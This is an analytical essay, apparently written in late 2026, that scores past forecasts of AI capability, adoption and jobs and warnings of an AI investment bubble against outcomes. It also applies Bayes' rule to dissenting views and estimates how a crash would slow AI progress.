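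The clearest miss was about adoption. Google was aiming for 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025, and Zitron wrote that the target was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu's strongest criticism is of this confidence, because outcomes that a forecaster treats as impossible should almost never happen. Zitron has since decided that putting dates on predictions isn't very useful, which makes him harder to refute. He has conceded limited improvement in the models in 2026.

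### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said at a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, and Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

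Hinton has a reasonable case on image analysis. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and answer for mistakes, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. Anyone who chose another career on Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand for radiologists.

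Elon Musk has made many dated forecasts, so his record is easy to check. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said he was sure there would be a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its first small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Its rival Waymo had been running driverless taxis for the public in Phoenix since 2020, so the technology was possible, and Musk was wrong mostly about his own company and the speed of expansion.

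He was also too early on general intelligence. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and in January 2026 he predicted this by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. One of his dates may eventually prove right, as Richebächer's repeated warnings about house prices did, but the earlier ones would still be wrong.

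Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. In October he said that the 90% forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. The figure at Google was then nearly half, and it was probably lower at most companies. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so the forecast is right for the firms at the frontier but too early for everybody else. The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of how much work AI has taken over, because people still decide what to build and check the result.

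### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 essay about the following five years turned out fairly accurate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander presents that essay as a reason to listen to him, but it is a modest reason, as it would be for anyone famous for one good forecast.

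AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year, but its authors' medians, the years by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Many readers took it as a firm prediction.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed twelve months after publication would happen after about eighteen. The project had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. Its forecast for OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion against an actual $20 billion. The project also found an error in a graph it had published, and the trend in task length was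 either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on which version of the graph is used.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, putting progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Their biggest measured miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They had also wrongly expected China's government to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and had overestimated security at the leading American companies. These misses were about politics and institutions, where Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had also been weakest.

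On task length, the scenario was much too fast, and the seven-month trend that looked sensible in March 2025 was much too slow. A central version of the scenario's original model implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% reliability, an easier standard.

AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved both earlier and later. The early entries here come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the coding dates come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

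| When | Kokotajlo's forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2027 | AI that matches top experts at almost everything |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Same |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Same |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Same |
| August 2026 | Even chance before 2029 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best humans without AI |
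| November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Same |

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had lengthened its timelines and now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Ten months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reversed most of that delay. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group's model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

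The forecasters revised their forecast in both directions, as honest forecasters should, and few others have published their own misses in this detail. But a reader who changed plans with each revision would have done so twice in a year. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) describes an outside project that also tracks the scenario, though it uses the forecasters' own grades as one of its reference points.

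Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similar long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts his main forecast, that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, as still open. It finds that AI revenue is well below his rough projection of about $100 billion a year. The highest estimate it cites, from March 2026, was about $60 billion.

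### What happened at work

Enthusiasts often assumed that once a model could do a task, it would soon be used for it everywhere. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that AI agents might join the workforce that year and change what companies produced. The more cautious *AI 2027* correctly predicted that agents for everyday errands would struggle to attract users that year.

Even skilled users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The trial was small, and the tools have improved greatly since. Lifland and colleagues report that a later METR study found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR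 thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the figure at four times. The speedup at most companies is probably closer to METR's estimate than to Anthropic's, since Anthropic's staff are unusually expert and have a stake in the answer.

Most forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and productivity cannot be checked yet. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The first of those years has passed without unemployment on that scale. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had suggested about 1.5 percentage points a year. Both forecasts run into the 2030s. Acemoglu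 assumed that AI would profitably take over only a small share of tasks, and the growth in capability since then makes that share look too low.

The history of electric motors would also suggest slow adoption, but it is a weaker guide to how many people will try a free product, as Zitron found with Gemini.

| Who | When | Capability | Adoption and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | November 2016 | Partly right on scans | Wrong on radiologists |
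| Musk | 2016–24 | Too early | Too early |
| LeCun | 2022–23 | Wrong | No dated claim |
| Marcus | 2022 and 2025 | Wrong about a wall, right for 2025 | Right for 2025 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Far too low | Open until 2030 |
| AI experts | 2022 | Too low | Open until 2030 |
| Tao | November 2024 | Too low | No claim |
| Zitron | 2024–26 | Wrong | Wrong on Gemini |
| Amodei | March and May 2025 | Right at Anthropic, too early elsewhere | Open until 2030 |
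| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Right direction, 65–90% of the speed | Right on revenue and agents, too early on politics |
| Silver | 2025 | Probably too slow | No claim |
| Cowen | 2025 | Probably right | No claim |

### The forecasts of November 2026

Several people changed their minds in the autumn of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had been a moderate sceptic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers, and he expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons were METR's report on Anthropic and the speed of progress in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

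A reader who uses AI at work replied that he saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agreed. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they cannot learn on the job as people do. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, which nobody has yet shown from start to finish.

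Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for the full automation of work was 2040. Yet even he made a forecast that a doubter in 2016 would have called wild. He expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any video game on Steam, the main online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

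Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a middle position. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and complained that people were only now making changes that the evidence had justified months before. Wider opinion had moved the same way. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups raised their expectations of the effect AI would have by 2040.

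In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, under a stricter definition.

Unlike Babson and Fisher, Erdil and Kokotajlo stated probabilities, so we can calculate their possible Brier scores in advance. Erdil gave 20% and Kokotajlo at least 50%, which we treat as 50%. If no intelligence explosion has produced such AI by 2029, Erdil will score 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.25, where lower is better. If one has, Erdil will score 0.64 and Kokotajlo 0.25. Either result would be weak evidence of who forecasts better, because it would come from a single question and an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five.

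## What has happened so far to the warnings about AI investment?

Critics who doubt AI investment have fared better than critics who doubt what AI can do, but nobody can yet say that they were right. On 4 December 2026 the main index of chip shares closed 36% below its June record, a heavy loss but not yet a bust. It was still far above its level on the day of every well-known warning from 2023 to 2025.

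### The warnings

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in September 2023 who was going to pay for all the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, so its sales are a rough guide to everybody's spending. Cahn redid his sum in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024):

1. Nvidia's data centre sales would soon reach $150 billion a year.
2. Chips are about half the cost of running a data centre, so the total cost would be $300 billion.
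3. Companies that use the computing power need a gross margin of about 50%, so their customers would have to pay $600 billion.

Cahn allowed for about $100 billion of AI revenue, which left a gap of $500 billion, up from $125 billion nine months earlier. He did not doubt the technology, but he called the belief that "we're all going to get rich quick" a delusion. He thought a glut of chips would hurt investors but give new companies cheap computing.

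His method gives a much larger figure today. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $430 billion, and AI customers would have to pay $1.7 trillion. Cahn compared his total with a single year of AI revenue, which is too harsh because chips last for several years. Spread over six years, $1.7 trillion is about $290 billion a year, though each further year of purchases would add to that annual amount.

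In June 2024 Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He doubted that AI would become cheap enough to replace low-paid work. Prices have since fallen quickly. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that lists signs of a bubble, cites a comparison in which a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cost $5.22 for work that cost $35 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lower prices weaken Covello's argument about costs but strengthen his doubts about profits, because American companies have to compete with them. Covello also warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst, and advised clients to keep their shares in companies that supplied the infrastructure.

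Jeremy Grantham compared AI with railways and the internet in March 2024. He wrote that such inventions often change the world as much as early investors hope, "but only after a substantial period of disappointment". Dean Baker, who had foreseen the falls in both internet shares and house prices, argued in 2025 that AI shares were in a bubble and that a crash would make households spend less, but he did not say when it would happen.

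Central banks were more cautious. The European Central Bank raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble in November 2024, and the Bank of England said in October 2025 that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased". The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, went further in its 2026 annual report, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*. It argued that the big technology companies may be overspending because each of them thinks only a few will survive. If they all compete for the same prize, their combined spending can exceed its value, even if AI works as well as they hope.

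### Optimists who worried about the money

In August 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI and that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money." He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, and he still planned to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. That October Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the boom an "industrial bubble" and compared it with biotechnology in the 1990s, when many investors lost money but patients got new medicines.

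Dario Amodei of Anthropic has explained how a company can be right about AI and still go bankrupt. Data centres take a year or two to build, so an AI company has to order computing power before it knows what it will earn. Suppose it has revenue of $10 billion, expects $100 billion in two years, and orders $60 billion of computing power for that year. If revenue quadruples to $40 billion instead, the company cannot pay for the computing power it ordered.

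### How growth could turn into losses

**Depreciation.** A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in total, so the equipment cost roughly $33 billion, or $5.6 billion a year over six years. If the equipment were obsolete after three years, the charge would be $11.1 billion a year.

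Depreciation also lags behind spending. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers in the first year, $120 billion in the second and $240 billion in the third, and writes them off over six years. Its yearly charge rises from $10 billion to $30 billion and then $70 billion. If it then stops buying, the charge stays at $70 billion for three more years, whatever happens to its revenue.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, made depreciation his main complaint on 10 November 2025. He wrote that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, yet its big customers had been lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion in 2026–28, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

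"Fraud" is too strong a word, because companies publish the useful lives they assume for their equipment and anyone can recalculate the depreciation using different ones. New chips do not make old ones worthless, and Nvidia replied that chips it had sold in 2020 were still in heavy use. But Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, partly because AI was developing so quickly.

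**Supplier-financed purchases.** In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips. AMD, a rival chipmaker, then offered OpenAI a stake in return for orders. Jim Chanos, a short seller who had bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, found it odd that demand was supposedly infinite and yet "the sellers keep subsidizing the buyers". The danger works like this, in invented figures:

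1. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company.
2. The AI company spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion.
3. Rising sales encourage other investors, who value the AI company more highly. The chipmaker adds the increase in the value of its stake to its profits.
4. The AI company runs out of money. The chipmaker writes off the stake, reverses the paper gain and loses a customer.

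*Portents Of Doom* cites Baolian Wang's finding that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains, mostly on paper, in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the combined earnings of S&P 500 companies by about 12%. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to telecom companies, and they lost money when those customers failed.

Companies that build data centres often borrow against long contracts with AI companies. According to one analysis quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon had about $2.1 trillion of signed contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of it. OpenAI loses money, so it needs new investors to meet its commitments. Its valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to about $852 billion in spring 2026, growing by at least two thirds in each funding round. OpenAI then planned a stock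 market listing that would have raised its valuation by only about a quarter, but postponed it.

If investors stop putting in more money, the AI company cuts its payments to the data centre's owner, who then cannot pay interest, and the lenders take the building. The data centre would probably keep running under a new owner who paid less for it, like a bankrupt railway.

### The reply

Bulls base most of their case on money that customers already pay. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, up 103% in a year, and that the company expects about $130 billion in the next. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share price reached a record $243.37 in early trading on 6 October, about 17 times expected profit per share. RCA, by comparison, traded at 72 times its earnings in 1929. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on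 Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) described Nvidia's valuation as close to its lowest in years.

A low multiple is reassuring only if the profits last. *Portents Of Doom* quotes analysts at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, who calculated in mid-2026 that Shiller's ratio for large American shares was 41, close to its dot-com peak. They also found that earnings were much further above trend than in 1929 or 2000. If AI spending slows, Nvidia's profits will fall, and its share price will fall with them even if investors go on paying 17 times earnings.

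The best direct evidence of demand comes from Warren and Gildea, who estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of data centres now in service. By that estimate, revenue could fall by 30% and still cover the cost. They contrast this with past busts, in which companies built ahead of paying customers.

Burry's point about depreciation could weaken the estimate, since halving the life of the equipment doubles its yearly depreciation charge. If depreciation currently makes up more than 43% of the yearly cost, doubling it would push coverage below 100%. The estimate would also be weaker if the revenue includes what OpenAI pays for computing, because some of that money comes from OpenAI's investors and not from its customers.

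The estimate also covers only the data centres already running. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to pay for those committed for the next two years. They add that buyers can still cancel undelivered chip orders. That would protect the buyers but hurt Nvidia.

The biggest buyers also had strong balance sheets, at least until recently. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Their free cash flow, the cash left after this spending, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan." Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion in 2027. By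 the end of September, Google's parent, Alphabet, had alone promised $924 billion of future purchases.

These companies have large profits from advertising, software and shopping, so few people expect them to go bankrupt. Oracle, OpenAI and specialists such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have much less to fall back on.

### Early December 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualised revenue is an estimate of a full year's sales based on recent ones, and OpenAI calculates it by combining its current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).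 Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the pause in revenue growth to OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast. Two flat months are too few to show that demand has peaked, particularly if some customers have moved to a rival.

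Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest share sale ever, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83, touched $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. They reached a new high on 4 December after rising for seven trading days, according to a headline on the page of the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，报9402.13点* (2026). That means a price above $115.10, more than 38% higher than the first buyers paid.

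Most other AI stocks also fell sharply that day. Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Xinhua reported that Oracle's shares had reached their lowest price in more than three years, which implies roughly $100 or less. That is around 70% below their close of about $328 in September 2025. The Associated Press attributed the selling to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres (*Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

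The chip index closed at a record 14,634.72 on 22 June. It lost 12.25% on 5 November and 10.73% on 20 November, and ended 4 December at 9,362.48, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). Late in November, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the wider American market was on course for its worst November since 2008.

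Some of the causes are ones the critics described. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Interest rates are also high, with the American government paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. But none of the critics predicted the personal scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, or the votes against new data centres in the November elections. Bomey also cites a report that American regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting, and Nvidia missed its 4 December deadline for filing its quarterly report. The result of that investigation matters because Nvidia's revenue figures support much of the bulls' case.

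### Prices then and now

The next table compares prices on the day of each warning with those on 4 December 2026, when Nvidia closed at about $139. Nvidia's early prices are adjusted for its 2024 share split, and the chip index figures are rounded.

| Warning | Chip index then | Change since | Nvidia then | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, September 2023 | 3,400 | +175% | $42 | +229% |
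| Grantham, March 2024 | 4,900 | +90% | $86 | +62% |
| Covello, June 2024 | 5,400 | +75% | $126 | +10% |
| European Central Bank, November 2024 | 4,900 | +90% | $146 | −5% |
| Altman, August 2025 | 5,800 | +60% | $182 | −24% |
| Chanos, October 2025 | 6,700 | +40% | $186 | −25% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | 6,800 | +40% | $189 | −27% |
| Burry, November 2025 | 7,100 | +30% | $199 | −30% |

All eight warnings have passed the warning-day test, but mostly because of dips that soon reversed. For example, the chip index fell below 3,600 in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs frightened investors, and then quadrupled in fourteen months. Present prices are more informative, but they give mixed results. Someone who sold Nvidia after any of the last five warnings is ahead, but someone who sold the whole chip index after any of the eight is behind, because other chipmakers did much better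 than Nvidia.

None of the warnings has yet passed or failed the bust test. To pass, the index would have to close below about 7,317 by June 2031, a further fall of 22%. If it sets a new record first, the five-year period restarts. Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall as a crash, and chip shares had already met that looser threshold by 20 November, when the index was 43% below its peak.

Burry has had one clearer success. He named Oracle as a company whose profits would be badly overstated, and its shares have lost more than half their value since. But the shares had peaked two months before he wrote, so his warning came too late to predict the start of the decline.

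*Portents Of Doom* said on 14 July 2026 that the bubble was about to deflate. That was three weeks after the chip index peaked but twelve weeks before Nvidia did, so whether the warning came before or after the peak depends on which peak is used. The same is true of the BIS report, which came out at about the same time.

Most of the bulls' financial forecasts can't be judged yet either. In October 2025 an investor suggested on a podcast that OpenAI might reach $100 billion of revenue in 2028 or 2029, and Altman replied, "How about '27?" OpenAI would now have to double its sales quickly to reach that figure in 2027. Amazon's chief executive expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. OpenAI is close to missing its own target for the end of 2026, with less than a month left.

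### The scores

| Who | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn | Right | Undecided | Nearly three years before the June 2026 peak |
| Grantham | Right so far | Undecided | More than two years before |
| Covello | Wrong on costs | Undecided, but right to advise holding on | Two years before |
| European Central Bank | No claim | Undecided | 19 months before |
| Baker | No claim | Undecided | About a year before |
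| Altman | Right so far | Undecided as a warning, and on $100 billion by 2027 | Ten months before |
| Chanos | No claim | Undecided | Eight months before |
| Bank of England | No claim | Undecided | Eight months before |
| Burry | Undecided on how long chips last | Undecided on the sector, right on Oracle | Seven months before |
| BIS | No claim | Undecided | Close to the peak |
| *Portents Of Doom* | No forecast | Undecided | Three weeks after |

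## How much should a dissenter's view change an estimate about AI?

Nearly every boom has dissenters, so their existence is very weak evidence that AI investment will end badly. A specific argument that a reader can check is much stronger evidence. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives, shows how much stronger. The same reasoning helps with two questions on which AI's optimists and pessimists disagree: whether a crash would slow the technology down, and whether railways and electricity are a fair comparison.

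### Bayes' rule with odds

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 75% chance is the same as odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the event happens, divided by how often it appears when the event doesn't.

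In this illustration, 300 of 400 booms go bust. That 75% is Warren and Gildea's bust rate for technologies that needed heavy construction, but the other percentages are invented. Dissenters speak up in 95% of the busts (285 booms) and 90% of the booms that hold (90 booms). Of the 375 booms with dissenters, 285 go bust, or 76%, so learning only that a boom has dissenters raises the estimated chance of a bust by one percentage point.

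If a specific, checkable argument about demand appears in 40% of the busts (120 booms) and 10% of the others (10 booms), then 120 of the 130 booms with such an argument go bust, or 92%. The table also uses a starting rate of 50%, roughly the crash rate for industries whose shares have doubled in two years.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 75% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warns of a bust | 95 / 90 = 1.06 | 76% | 51% |
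| Nobody warns of a bust | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | 60% | 33% |
| A checkable demand argument | 40 / 10 = 4 | 92% | 80% |
| No such argument | 60 / 90 = 0.67 | 67% | 40% |

The 10% is the weakest figure, because nobody has counted how often good arguments about demand appear in booms that turn out well. They do appear in some, such as the British railway boom of the 1830s, about which Mill and McCulloch had reasonable doubts. If they appear in 30% of such booms, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.33 and the estimate rises from 75% to only 80%.

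Jeremy Grantham has made no bullish graded prediction since 2022. He would probably be warning whether or not a crash was coming, so his latest warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A warning from the *Era*'s columnist carried more information because the columnist had earlier favoured railway shares.

A reader can also count the same evidence twice. Two checkable arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise an estimate from 75% to 98%, but only if they were independent. In October 2026 the investor Ruchir Sharma warned in *Foreign Affairs* about technology companies financing their own customers and about hidden debts such as leases, which he expected to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years (虎嗅, *谁会刺破AI泡沫*, 2026). Nine days later the research firm TS Lombard made much the same case, putting the hidden liabilities at $1.5–2 trillion, so the two warnings are closer to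 one piece of evidence than two.

Enthusiasts' forecasts overlap in the same way. The METR report that led the AI Futures Project and Dwarkesh Patel to shorten their timelines in November 2026 also prompted new predictions from Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. A reader who has already taken that report into account should not change their estimate again for each of these forecasts.

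### Questions to ask about any forecast

- **Which claim is it?** A warning about debt is a financing claim, and a high score on a mathematics test does not answer it. With AI, capability and adoption also need separate answers.
- **By what date?** In Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, Ed Zitron wrote that he was "hesitant to make any direct timelines", although the title contains a year. Readers who want to score a warning like this have to settle beforehand whether the year is part of it.
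- **What would refute it?** A good answer is a number that somebody else will publish, such as a company's revenue or the level of an index.
- **Has the "impossible" thing already happened?** Yann LeCun's example of the object on the moving table lasted about a year. A sceptic's example may come from a model that is several versions old, so it's worth trying again on a current one.
- **What does the speaker gain?** Short sellers profit when shares fall, newsletter writers gain subscribers from alarming forecasts, and company heads own shares. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay proposing legal limits on how quickly companies use new AI models to improve the next ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

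A speaker's interest in a claim lowers its likelihood ratio, because the speaker had a reason to make it whether or not it was true, though the claim may still be true. A warning against the speaker's own interest, like the one from Canadian Marconi's managers, has a higher ratio.

### Would a crash slow AI down?

AI companies need ever more computing power, which they call compute, and investors pay for much of it. If the money stopped, progress might too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a model:

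1. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute.
3. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates. Given the first two steps, this implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

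In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope linking compute to time horizon fitted the 30 data points well, although the trend flattened slightly for the largest models. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers do not call the test decisive.

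They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

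This scenario is a planned slowdown, and a crash could be sharper and come sooner. But its dates assume that time horizons double every seven months, and they have been doubling about twice as fast. METR's latest figures are a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. If a crash halved the growth rate tomorrow, it would take about nineteen months. The delay is under a year because fast progress has left fewer doublings to go. The weaknesses of METR's figures also apply to this calculation.

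The closest published estimate of the effect of a sudden cut in research compute comes from a proposal to slow AI deliberately. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies limit the share of their compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027, a cut of about three quarters, would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year.

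Unlike a cap, a crash would reduce the supply of new chips but leave companies free to use whatever chips they had for research. A company short of cash might choose to serve paying customers instead.

Smaller disruptions seem to matter little. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. Larsen, Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to speed up its own development, so their estimates share that assumption.

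#### Why the delay might be short

Data centres, like railways, can keep operating after their owners run out of money. Those under construction would probably keep opening for some time after a crash, as British railway lines did after 1845, and new owners who bought data centres cheaply could rent out the chips for less.

Compute growth may also slow without a crash because of longer construction times. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to construction time, which moves the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Some of the delays after a crash would therefore have happened anyway. Companies could also keep increasing the compute for their largest training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by taking it from other uses.

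Algorithms keep improving as well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, so after two years the same chips could do about twelve times as much work. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 2 to 37 times. In their model, the improvement would also fade if companies stopped adding compute for experiments. METR took a middle view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and extra work on algorithms to partly offset this.

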